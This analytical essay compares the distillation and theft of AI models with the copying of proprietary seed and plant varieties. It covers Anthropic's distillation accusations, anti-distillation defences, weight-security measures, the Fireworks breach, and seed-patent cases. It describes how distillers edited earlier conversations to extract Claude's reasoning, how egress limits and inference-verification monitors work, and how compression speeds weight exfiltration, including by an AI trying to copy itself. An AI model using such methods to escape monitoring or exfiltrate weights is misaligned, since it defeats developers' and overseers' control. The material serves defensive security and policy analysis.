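In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A rival corn breeder would have needed several growing seasons to get anything from a new hybrid.

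CNAS quotes Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used to train its reasoning model, R1, and concludes that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". A third would be only about 8 to 21 times as large. The companies' shares were also very unequal. If all the exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek's 150,000 would come to about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. The exchange counts leave out any that Anthropic failed to detect.

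The benefit is harder to measure than the volume. CNAS explains that measuring it directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and software than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this if science and software skills are easier to extract, but so could developers giving priority to useful skills. CNAS argues that firms in such a competitive market would be unlikely to make this effort if it didn't help them. The argument is reasonable, but it shows only that the companies expected to gain, not how much they gained.

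### The advisory of September 2026

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026, in a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

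According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests across cloud providers, services that pass requests on to several developers, and a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", which get round the American developers' ban on Chinese customers. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

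Parts of the advisory are weaker. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain some of the list, but the dates as given can't all be right. The list for Moonshot includes an open-weight model, GPT-oss-20b, which the company could have downloaded. The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they inferred this, without direct evidence that the state had directed the campaigns.

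China rejected the accusations the next day. The foreign ministry's spokesperson called them unfounded and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer the Associated Press's request for comment. The commerce ministry's spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, accused the United States of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*).

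### Is distillation theft?

The two governments agree on more than their language suggests, since the American agencies also call distillation a legitimate technique. Anthropic says that leading developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. This isn't in itself a double standard, because a company needs nobody's consent to distil its own model. The Chinese complaint would be stronger if American companies were also distilling their rivals' models without permission.

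Unauthorised distillation remains in dispute, and getting a model's answers raises different legal questions from training on them. CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials to access an American model may be wire fraud and may break the main US law against computer intrusion, but these possible crimes concern only access. Training on another model's answers is harder to call theft, because the developer still has its model, the distiller never has access to the weights, and in many cases someone has paid for the answers. Developers' terms of use forbid such training, but a breach of contract is not usually theft.

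Suppose a seed company refuses to sell to a competitor, and the competitor buys the seed under a false name and breeds from it. The purchase is dishonest, but the breeding is ordinary work that many countries expressly allow. By the same reasoning, the American case is strongest where it rests on evidence of false accounts and disguised traffic, and weakest where it rests on the claim that the resulting skills are stolen property.

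CNAS's definition of "adversarial" distillation also requires that the resulting model be for a foreign adversary or for a company under an adversary's jurisdiction. A French or American rival could use the same false accounts to train the same kind of model without meeting the definition. That requirement may suit national security policy, but it is a poor test of whether someone has taken another's property.

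### Countermeasures and what they cost honest users

Developers first try to identify distillers and block them. A single question rarely reveals a distiller, so Anthropic looks for thousands of similar questions from accounts that share payment details or act in coordination. Distillers respond by mixing their requests with other people's. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing each account as it was banned. Developers could detect more of such a network by sharing information, as the advisory recommends, but CNAS reports that uncertainty about antitrust and privacy law has slowed this sharing.

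Another approach is to make the answers less useful for training. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine such defences on a student model trained on 10,000 of a teacher model's answers. Without any defence, the student scored 67.8 percent on competition mathematics problems. Rewording the answers as freely as possible did not lower the score, which was 69.4 percent. Replacing 30 percent of the answers with wrong ones barely affected the student's mathematics or programming, although its conversation got somewhat worse. Only removing the teacher's working made a large difference, cutting the mathematics score to 31.4 percent. Programming did not suffer, probably because a finished program already shows most of what the student needs to learn.

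Removing the working also makes the model less useful to honest users, because anyone who wants to follow or check a solution gets only the final answer. This is probably less of a problem for the leading commercial models, which write their reasoning separately from the answer, so a developer can hide the reasoning and leave the answer intact. The protection may also be weaker than it appears from the scores, because Jiang's distiller asked each question only once and used whatever came back, and a cleverer distiller would do better.

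Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, found that the same published defence could look effective or ineffective depending on how many questions they assumed the distiller could ask and what the API allowed. They warn that a developer or regulator who relies on a test against a weak distiller may have a false sense of security.

Newer defences are designed to spare honest users. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes generating answers in a way that leaves each ordinary user's results undistorted but makes answers pooled from many accounts less useful for training. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes changing the style of answers, but not their correctness, when a request looks like distillation. This depends on the provider being able to tell distillers from customers.

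The same difficulty affects the advisory's most contentious recommendation, that developers should "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. According to SecureWorld, the alterations could include shallower reasoning, and the agencies want developers to make them without telling the account holder, since a distiller who knew would switch to another route. But a company that runs a large evaluation or processes millions of documents can look much like a distiller. It can complain if a developer blocks it by mistake, but it may never find out that it is being given worse answers. Now that the advice is public, any heavy user has reason to wonder whether this is happening to them.

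Anthropic has concentrated on protecting Claude's reasoning. Its API returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and customers' software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue. Some distillers found they could get Claude to reveal the reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks whether the conversation still matches the one that produced the reasoning, and returns an error if it doesn't. The check first applied to accounts opened from 31 August 2026, and on the newest models it applies to everyone.

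Honest developers also edit conversations, for example to shorten a long one or to change the tools available to the model. They now have to rewrite their software or let the API discard the old reasoning. Discarding it can make Claude produce considerably more text, which the developers pay for. Anthropic also blocks requests that appear to be attempts to extract the reasoning. The company reports that it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, and that it has charged for blocked requests since late September. An honest company sending 100,000 requests a day could therefore have almost 100 of them wrongly blocked each day and still pay for them.

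Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these measures have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning. Distillers can still collect ordinary answers, which were enough to teach programming in Jiang's test. The estimate also can't include extraction that Anthropic hasn't noticed.

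A distiller who can't get Claude's reasoning may turn to another company's model. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reported a flaw at OpenAI that had let researchers move reasoning between models. Developers also have a financial reason to do less than they could to stop distillers, who are paying customers. According to 许, Anthropic gave up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic, and a competitor with weaker defences could collect that money instead.

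## Guarding the original

Someone who obtains a model's weights or a hybrid's parent lines can copy the original exactly, while a rival who distils the model or breeds from the hybrid seed gets only an imitation. Plant breeders have often failed to guard their originals. Where the route is known, the plant has often passed through people or institutions that had permission to hold it.

### How plant breeders lost control

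The most famous theft was by someone who had not been given access. In May 2011 a field manager for Pioneer found Mo Hailong, who worked for the Chinese agricultural company DBN, on his knees in a newly planted Iowa cornfield that held inbred parent lines. Mo and several colleagues were collecting material from Pioneer's and Monsanto's fields to send to China. In *United States v. Mo Hailong* he pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets, and in 2016 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Mo could get to the plants because a company that keeps its parent lines secret still has to grow them outdoors, in fields that a stranger can reach from the road.

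Corteva, which now owns Pioneer, had a dispute over seed that had been released openly. Words alone can't fully describe a plant, so patent applicants often deposit seed along with their written disclosure. Murphy (2024), the federal judge in *Corteva Agriscience LLC v. Inari Agriculture, Inc*, described one such deposit. To support a patent on insect-resistant corn, the company placed at least 2,500 seeds with ATCC, a nonprofit depository in Virginia. Once the patent office allowed the claims, the public could get samples.

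Inari, a younger company that edits plant genes, obtained hundreds of Corteva's seeds this way. According to Corteva's account, which Murphy set out when he refused to dismiss the case, Inari bought the seeds under an agreement that allowed research but prohibited commercial use. A consultant in Massachusetts received them, arranged the plant-health certificate and sent them to Inari's Belgian affiliate, where US patents presumably did not apply. Corteva alleged that Inari multiplied the seeds there and used them to develop commercial varieties. In 2021 Inari told Corteva that it had been working on two of Corteva's engineered traits, and offered not to sell corn containing them without a licence if Corteva would collaborate on soybeans. Corteva refused, and sued in September 2023.

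Inari's *Setting the Record Straight on the Corteva Litigation* (2026) denies wrongdoing. It argues that Inari bought every sample lawfully, that Corteva's own patents had promised public access, and that Corteva had itself bought and analysed thousands of competitors' samples from the same depository. The US Justice Department supported part of Inari's position. According to Bloomberg Law's *Corteva Seed-Tech Case Draws DOJ Caution on Broad Patent Rights* (2026), the department told the court that patent owners can't use infringement law to block people from "reading" a deposited seed to understand the invention.

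Corteva did not object to reading, but it argued that the purchases were unauthorised from the start because Inari secretly intended to use the seed commercially (The Capitol Forum, *The Checkbox That Could Break the Patent Bargain*). Inari replied that neither Corteva nor the depository had any right to restrict what buyers did. Corteva's wider complaint, as MLex (2026) summarises it, was that Inari had treated the deposits as raw material for an extensive commercial programme.

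Corteva and Inari settled three days into the trial, before the jury reached a verdict (Law360, *Seed Patent Fight Settles 3 Days Into Trial*). *Seed Innovation Case Ends with Settlement* (Martin, 2026) gives the terms that the companies made public at the end of September 2026. Inari will destroy the material it got from the deposits and related material it developed from them, and the deal transfers intellectual property in the edited versions of Corteva's traits. The companies also plan to negotiate some licences. These terms look favourable to Corteva, but they don't establish what the next buyer may do with a deposited seed.

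Breeders can avoid this exposure by choosing a variety certificate under the 1970 Act instead of a utility patent. Murphy points out that seed deposited for a certificate goes to a government store in Colorado, which doesn't release it to the public until the certificate expires. A utility patent gives the owner more power over replanting, but if the breeder deposits seed to get one, competitors can obtain that seed while the patent is still in force.

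### Citrus and strawberries

Fruit breeders in Japan have had an even harder time. *Can New Law End Outflow of Japanese Agricultural Brands?* (2026) describes a sweet mandarin called Asuki, which Japan's national agricultural research organisation, NARO, applied to register in 2017. Seedlings went on sale in Japan in December 2020, but shoppers had begun to see Asuki saplings on Chinese sales sites that April, with fruit already on them and reviews praising the sweetness.

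Nobody knows how the variety left Japan. A grafted citrus tree usually needs a few years to fruit, so if the trees were genuine, someone had probably taken the material soon after NARO applied for registration, or before. NARO could do little, because a Japanese breeder's right begins only at registration, which came in 2022. Japan revised its law in July 2026 to prevent the export of varieties still waiting for approval.

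Ehime Prefecture guarded its own citrus, Beni Princess, much more closely. It turns away visitors from abroad and sells seedlings only through licensed businesses. Sellers on a Chinese website have nonetheless offered trees under that name. Ehime applied to register the variety in China in 2019 and was still waiting for a decision in 2026. Its governor, Nakamura Tokihiro, said in June 2026 that some countries require a local growing trial before they register a variety, so the prefecture had had to send saplings abroad. Some people now suspect that the authorities who received them did not look after them properly, but nobody has traced the trees on sale to a trial plot.

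Ehime faced an unpleasant choice. Under the UPOV convention, a breeder who wants protection in a foreign country has to apply there within a fixed period after the first sales, and may have to hand over a living copy of the plant to get it. The breeders of Shine Muscat, a Japanese grape, missed that window, and by 2020 Chinese growers had 53,000 hectares of it, about 30 times the Japanese area.

The evidence is clearer for strawberries. South Korean farmers who had contracts with the Japanese owners of two varieties, Akihime and Red Pearl, passed plants to third parties. They then worked with outsiders to breed a new variety, Seolhyang, which now accounts for 90 percent of the country's strawberry growing.

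In these cases the contract farmers, the depository's customer and the suspected foreign registrars all had permission to hold the plant, and the owner could see very little of what happened after handing it over. But these few well-known cases are not a fair sample, because a leak through a contractor leaves names and paperwork that a stranger cutting a branch at night does not. Unexplained losses like Asuki may therefore include a good deal of ordinary theft.

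### Fewer copies and fewer people

Many people and organizations also handle an AI developer's weights. Its staff need them for research, cloud companies own many of the machines that run them, and outside bodies may ask for them for testing. The Beni Princess case is a reason for a government to test a model on the developer's own computers where it can, because a regulator's copy would also have to be guarded.

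The standard recommendations come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. It advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, watch for disloyal employees, hire outsiders to attempt a realistic break-in, and use several layers of defence in case one fails. The security specialist Alec Muffett quotes these recommendations and disagrees with them in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*.

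The case for fewer copies is partly arithmetic. If each copy has a probability q of leaking in a year, and the leaks are independent, then with n copies

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 1 percent, ten copies give a 10 percent chance of a leak within the year, and a hundred copies give 63 percent. Real leaks aren't independent, since an intruder who finds a flaw in one server can often use it on the others, and a well-guarded copy is safer than a forgotten backup. But the formula shows why a popular model is hard to protect. Each group of chips that serves customers needs a full set of weights, so the number of copies grows with sales.

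Access control limits what any one person can do with those copies. In a strict system, engineers can run the model or measure its performance but can't read the file, a second person must approve any transfer, and the system records each request in a log that the engineers can't alter. Contract growers have never worked under comparable controls, because anyone who tends a strawberry plant can take a runner from it.

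RAND also proposed a scale for judging the result. As Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise it, the five security levels describe systems that can probably stop increasingly capable attackers:

1. amateurs;
2. professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whatever target looks easy;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
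4. most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, such as major states' intelligence services;
5. most of the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

RAND allows more doubt at the fifth level, where it asks only that a developer could plausibly claim this much protection.

Developers' public commitments in 2025 stopped short of the top of this scale. That May, Anthropic began applying a stricter security standard to Claude Opus 4. The standard included more than 100 controls, among them an early form of egress limit and a requirement for two people to authorise access to the weights. Anthropic designed it mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not promise that it would stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended higher levels on RAND's scale for models with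 more dangerous abilities. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, required the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. All three left companies considerable freedom to decide how much security was enough.

Anthropic's exception for insiders is understandable, since some employees need access to do their jobs, but it is also the gap that would worry a plant breeder most.

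### How long a theft takes

Guards can also make use of the size of the file. A strawberry runner fits in a pocket, but a large model's weights fill whole disks, and a thief who is not in the building has to send them out over a network, where an egress limit slows him down. Each parameter takes up a certain number of bits, there are 8 bits in a byte, and so

time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ (8 × bytes per second).

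For a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, and a limit of 1 megabyte per second,

10¹² × 16 ÷ (8 × 10⁶) = 2 million seconds ≈ 23 days.

An unrestricted 1-gigabit line would carry the same file in about four and a half hours. The limit applies to anyone who tries to send the file, including an AI system trying to copy itself. It works even if nobody has noticed the intruder, and the owner has a chance to detect the transfer during those 23 days.

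*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) gives a simple model of the chance that a theft succeeds. If the defender has a fixed probability p of detecting the theft each day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p were 5 percent, an invented figure, a 23-day theft would succeed about 31 percent of the time.

Compression helps a thief, who can shrink a model further than a company would to run it cheaply. The company needs the small version to work well straight away, but the thief can take one that barely works and repair it with extra training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, and after repair it had lost only 1.6 percent of its accuracy on a standard test of knowledge. They call this a 16-fold reduction,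 although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The table applies such figures to the trillion-parameter example.

| Bits per parameter | Time at 1 megabyte per second | Chance of escaping detection at 5 percent a day | Evidence that the model would still be useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23 days | 31% | Full precision |
| 4 | 5.8 days | 74% | Companies commonly run models this way |
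| 1.15 | 40 hours | 92% | Shown on a model of 1.5 billion parameters |
| 0.1 | 3.5 hours | 99% | Only suggested, for a model of 70 billion |

The last row deserves some scepticism. Brown and colleagues infer it from how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, but they did not show that a repaired model of that size performed well. The second row is undisputed, though, and even there the delay is three-quarters shorter. An owner should therefore calculate any egress limit for the smallest version worth stealing.

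Customers' needs determine how low the limit can go. Brown and colleagues assume that an average text-only user receives about ten pages, or 5,000 words, a day. At roughly 6 bytes a word, that is 30 kilobytes, so a limit of 1 megabyte per second, or 86 gigabytes a day, could serve nearly 3 million such users if their requests were spread evenly. The largest services have many more customers, and pictures, speech and video require far more data than text. Owners also have to limit the total for all their servers, because thousands of machines that each leak a small part of the file can quickly leak all of it.

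### Checking the answers and scrambling the memory

A limit high enough to serve customers still lets a lot of data out, and an intruder who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in what look like ordinary answers. Rinberg and colleagues tested a defence that relies on how language models generate answers. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using a pseudorandom number generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, question and seed can therefore work out almost exactly what the answer should have been.

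In this design, a separate, better-protected computer runs the same model over the answers that the main servers have produced. It can do this several times faster than they wrote them, because it already has the whole text and doesn't need to generate it word by word. It then scores each token by how likely an honest server was to choose it with that random seed. Small differences are normal because chips round their arithmetic in slightly different ways. A server that is hiding data in its answers has to choose some tokens to encode that data, and those tokens stand out unless the intruder keeps the changes within the range of the rounding errors.

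On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5 percent of what the channel could otherwise carry. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, on a service that sends out about a terabyte of data a day, the check would lengthen the covert theft of a 1-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200.

If the terabyte is the uncompressed size and a thief could compress it sixteenfold, he would need about 12.5 days instead of 200. That is still far longer than the hour and a half he would need without the check.

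It is unclear how many false alarms from the check would need investigating, because Rinberg and colleagues give the rate as below 1 in 100 in one place and as 1 in 10,000 in another. They also tested only models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than the ones most worth stealing. The check doesn't help if the thief takes a backup by another route, or if the model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. But it also catches ordinary software faults, so it is useful to the owner even when no one is trying to steal the weights.

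Thieves may also be able to steal a model's weights without touching the developer's software. Developers often rent chips in other companies' data centres, where a neighbouring customer or someone with physical access to the machines may be able to copy the raw contents of a chip's memory. Standard software makes the copy easy to interpret because it stores the weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a regular order. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) scatters the weights around the memory and shuffles their order. The legitimate program has a map of where they are and runs almost as fast as before, but a thief who copies only the raw memory doesn't get the map.

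Jain and colleagues aim to make theft harder and don't claim to make it impossible. An attacker who controls the operating system or firmware of the machine that serves the model can read the map and defeat the scheme. Confidential computing, a form of hardware protection, guards against some of these attackers by encrypting data as it moves between chips and by keeping out the cloud company's own software. But according to Jain and colleagues, it slows the model by 10 to 20 percent, has to cover every machine involved, and leaves the weights unencrypted in the chip's main memory. They propose using scrambling alongside it. Both defences are meant for developers whose weights sit on someone else's machines, much as a seed company's parent lines grow on a contract farmer's land.

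### The Fireworks breach

In autumn 2026, weights left a company's control through a supplier. Fireworks AI runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, many of which use it to adapt open-weight models. On 6 October, it found that someone had used its internal credentials without permission to get into customer accounts. On 24 October, intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through an attack on an outside cloud provider and ran their own program there.

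*警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that the company's first notice said there was no sign that anyone had accessed customers' models or datasets. The company had to correct this a month later, in a 9 November update quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The update said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Secrets here are the digital keys that let one system into another.

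Claims Journal links the models to the early October breach, while 林's account seems to place their theft in the later one. It is also unclear what "incomplete" means. 林's Chinese word for it could mean that the intruders got only parts of the files, but 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, writes of unfinished weights, which suggests whole files from models still in training. That would be worse for the customers, since a half-trained model may already work quite well.

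The thieves who breached Fireworks were probably looking mainly for access keys, though model weights were apparently within their reach. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed the first attack on a well-known criminal group with financial motives, and that Fireworks linked its breaches to a wave of "LLMJacking", in which thieves steal access to AI models and resell it. The victim is left with the bill, which has exceeded $100,000 in a single day for some companies. Thieves can make money this way without owning a model or the chips to run it.

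Authorised access was again the weak point. Uber, one of the affected customers, said that the attacker had used the supplier's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), Uber's alerts never went off. Alerts designed to detect unauthorised users don't respond to valid credentials, so an egress limit, which caps outgoing data for every user, is a useful second barrier.

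Fireworks replaced the stolen credentials, removed privileges that its accounts didn't need and closed off network routes. 杨 reports that it also suspended self-service uploads and downloads of datasets for some kinds of work and moved some training jobs to a more isolated environment. Most of these steps appear in some form on RAND's list from two years earlier.

### Is it pointless?

Muffett thinks so. He calls RAND's advice "great infosec policy" but "utterly useless in the real world" for something as big as frontier model weights. He compares it with earlier attempts to control the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and copied music and films, all of which he watched fail. His main example is Unix, which AT&T owned. The company gave universities the source code under severe legal restrictions, because researchers couldn't work without it. From about 1975 to 1995,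 people largely ignored the restrictions and passed copies around. Then Linux, a free replacement, became good enough to use, and most commercial versions of Unix died out. He concludes that AI companies and countries should publish freely and compete by moving faster.

His history is a good argument against lending the original to hundreds of universities and relying on a licence to stop it from spreading. It is less relevant to weights kept on a few closely monitored systems that limit how fast data can leave. Music is an even weaker comparison, since record companies sold a complete copy to every customer. Corn is a closer one, and seed companies have made money from secret parent lines since the 1930s despite thieves like Mo.

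The Linux example is harder to answer. Other programmers wrote Linux without a leak from AT&T, and it made AT&T's secret code worthless. If an open-weight model will soon match a closed one, guarding the closed one helps only until then. The Commerce Department used similar reasoning when it exempted weaker closed models from its export control.

But delaying a theft can still help a lot, because the weights only need protection while they are valuable. Rinberg and colleagues point out that if a theft takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. Suppose an equally good open model will appear in 180 days. A thief who needs 23 days to get the weights out has a 157-day advantage over everyone who waits for the open model. If the theft takes 200 days, he could download the open model 20 days before he finishes.

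By this measure, delay is worth more to an AI developer than to a fruit breeder. A good citrus variety can sell for decades, so preventing copying for two more years protects only a small part of its earnings. A leading AI model may lose most of its commercial advantage within a year.

The calculation is different if the worry is misuse of the model. A stolen model that can help an attacker doesn't become harmless when a better one comes out, and Muffett, who writes mainly about technological leadership, doesn't address this. Delaying the theft is useful if defenders use the time. For example, if the model can find flaws in software, its developer can use it to find and repair many of them before a thief has a copy. But a few extra months of secrecy won't make much difference if the necessary defence would take ten years to build.

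## Setting the terms on which copies change hands

A soybean company has to hand over living seed to get paid, and a developer who publishes an open-weight model gives away the whole file. Guarding the original does little to help these owners, so they try to limit copying by attaching conditions to each copy, such as a ban on replanting or on commercial use. Seed companies have defended such conditions in American courts for more than twenty years, mostly with success. Developers of open models have written similar conditions but have hardly tested them in court.

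### Why one sale could end the business

Under patent exhaustion, an authorised sale leaves the buyer free to use or resell the item but not to make another. Freeman Rosenzweig describes the rule as a defence a buyer can raise when sued by the patent owner for infringement. The rule reflects an old objection in English and American law to sellers who try to control goods they no longer own. The Supreme Court has said, for example, that a shop that repairs and resells used cars would struggle if the makers of thousands of parts kept their patent rights after the first sale.

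A right to use seed could ruin a seed company if it included the right to replant the harvest. At the 81-fold increase calculated earlier, a farmer who bought enough soybeans for one acre could supply himself and 80 neighbours with enough for an acre each the following year, and the company would have been paid for one acre.

Monsanto, an American seed and chemical company, dealt with this risk by contract. It had engineered soybeans to survive glyphosate, the weedkiller it sold as Roundup, and it required everyone who grew these "Roundup Ready" beans to accept a technology agreement. Freeman Rosenzweig lists the terms of a 2019 version, which required growers to buy from authorised companies, pay a technology fee and plant the seed only once. They could not save any of the harvest for replanting, pass seed to anyone else for planting, or use it for breeding or research. Because a saved bean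 looks just like a bought one, Monsanto's agreements have also given it rights to inspect growers' fields and records.

The agreement also gives the farmer permission to grow the first crop. He needs it because exhaustion doesn't cover making new copies, and even the first crop from purchased seed contains new copies of the patented genes. When the Supreme Court heard *Bowman v. Monsanto*, Justice Stephen Breyer suggested that, on Monsanto's theory, growing the first crop would be as much a violation as growing any later one, and that this was why the company gave its buyers a licence.

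### The beans from the grain elevator

Monsanto's agreement had a gap. It let farmers sell their harvest as a commodity, usually to a grain elevator, a business that stores and resells crops in bulk. People who bought beans from the elevator did not sign an agreement. They were supposed to eat the beans or feed them to animals, but the beans could still grow if planted.

Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, planted soybeans twice a year. For his main crop, he bought Roundup Ready seed and kept to the agreement. He thought the late-season crop was too risky to justify the price of new seed, so he planted cheap beans from a grain elevator. Many of these beans carried the Roundup Ready trait because it was common among local farmers' soybeans. Bowman sprayed his field with glyphosate, which killed the plants without the trait, and saved beans from the survivors for the next year's late planting.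 He started in 1999, according to Oyez (2012), an archive of Supreme Court cases, and Monsanto examined his planting in 2006. By the time the company sued, he had done this for eight seasons.

*Patent Exhaustion Doctrine Does Not Permit a Farmer to Reproduce Patented Seeds* (Paul, Kacedon and Mourad, 2013) sets out Bowman's two arguments. He argued that the patent on the beans was exhausted because local farmers had sold them to the elevator with Monsanto's permission, and that he had merely used them as farmers normally use seed. He also argued that soybeans replicate naturally, so the planted bean had made the copies, not him. The trial court rejected his defence and awarded Monsanto $84,456, or about $10,600 for each season. The appeals court agreed that he had "created a newly infringing article."

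In May 2013 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Bowman. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that he could resell the elevator beans, eat them or feed them to his animals. But exhaustion applied only to the beans he had bought, not to the new ones he had grown from them. If it covered both, she wrote in a passage quoted by SCOTUSblog, the patent would "provide scant benefit", because other seed companies could soon reproduce and sell the product. Kagan also pointed out that a ruling for Bowman would make a utility patent worth no more than a certificate under the 1970 Act, which lets farmers save seed.

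She rejected his other argument, which she called the "blame-the-bean defense." Bowman had controlled the copying by choosing when to plant, spraying the field and harvesting the crop.

The Court deliberately kept its ruling narrow and did not decide what would happen if an item copied itself outside the buyer's control, or if copying was "a necessary but incidental step in using the item for another purpose."

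### Did the bean or the farmer make the copy?

Monsanto's general counsel welcomed the decision as an assurance to investors. The patent scholar Kevin Collins explains in Washington University in St. Louis' *Supreme Court decision closes loophole in Monsanto’s business model* that the ruling stopped customers from setting up "farm-factories" to produce soybeans that compete with Monsanto's. The Center for Food Safety, a campaign group quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Farmer loses seed patent case*, complained that the Court had attributed the seeds' reproduction to farmers instead of nature. Techdirt's *Monsanto Wins Case Of Seed Patents* (2013) found it ridiculous that someone could infringe a patent by legally buying a thing and letting it do what it naturally does.

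The critics are right that Bowman did not make soybeans the way a factory makes tractors. But his plants' resistance to glyphosate was no surprise to him, because a farmer sprays it on soybeans only if he expects them to survive. The critics' objection is stronger for a farmer who doesn't know that patented plants are growing in his field. In principle he could be liable too, because American law doesn't require an infringer to know about the patent.

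This has been less of a danger in practice. Holman called lawsuits against such farmers largely hypothetical in 2015, although he warned that changes in the market could make them real. Monsanto's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the damages would be zero, because a farmer who didn't want the trait and gained nothing from it would have owed no royalty. Even so, the farmer has to rely on a court to value his gain at nothing, or on Monsanto not to sue.

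Scholars have suggested several ways to protect accidental copiers. Holman would borrow from copyright law, which has already dealt with inadvertent copying of software. Adanna Uwazurike, whose proposal Freeman Rosenzweig summarises, would treat making a self-replicating product as infringement only if the person knew that it infringed. This would protect innocent farmers, but it would also give farmers a reason not to ask what they were planting.

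Freeman Rosenzweig thinks the law needs no new rule. She combines *Bowman* with a later Supreme Court case to produce a test that she calls "Bowmark":

1. Did someone do something that made use of the patented knowledge? If not, nobody has infringed and exhaustion doesn't arise.
2. If so, had the owner authorised the sale of that very copy, and did the person only use, import or resell it? If he made another copy, exhaustion doesn't protect him.

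She applies this to a farmer who buys a field with a patented crop already growing in it. The patent rights are exhausted in whatever exists at the moment of sale, down to the individual cells, but not in whatever grows afterwards under his care. A single plant could therefore be partly exhausted and partly infringing. She admits that the result is bizarre but considers it workable. No court would actually sort the cells, and Monsanto's licence deals with the situation more practically by requiring anyone who sells such a field to tell the buyer that he needs his own agreement.

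Copying that is incidental to another purpose is harder to define. Kagan's only guidance was a reference to the copyright rule that lets the owner of a computer program make a copy if running the program requires one. Freeman Rosenzweig considers research and plant breeding as possible examples, but doubts that the Court would excuse them. Congress included an exemption for research and breeding in the 1970 Act but not in patent law, and the Court had already refused to give Bowman the equivalent of the Act's saved-seed exemption under patent law.

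### The printer cartridges

Four years after *Bowman*, the Court took away much of a patent owner's power to enforce conditions on goods it had sold. The printer company Lexmark sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. Other companies collected, refilled and resold the empty cartridges. Lexmark sued for patent infringement, relying on appeals-court decisions that had let sellers enforce clear single-use conditions through such suits since 1992.

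The Supreme Court's *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc.* (2017) rejected Lexmark's claim. Selling a cartridge ended Lexmark's patent rights in it, even if the conditions of sale were clear and enforceable as a contract. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Holds That Patent Exhaustion Applies to All Sales* (2017) notes that sellers might still rely on contract law but could face practical limits. Lexmark clearly faced one, because its contracts were with its customers and its complaint was against the companies that refilled the cartridges.

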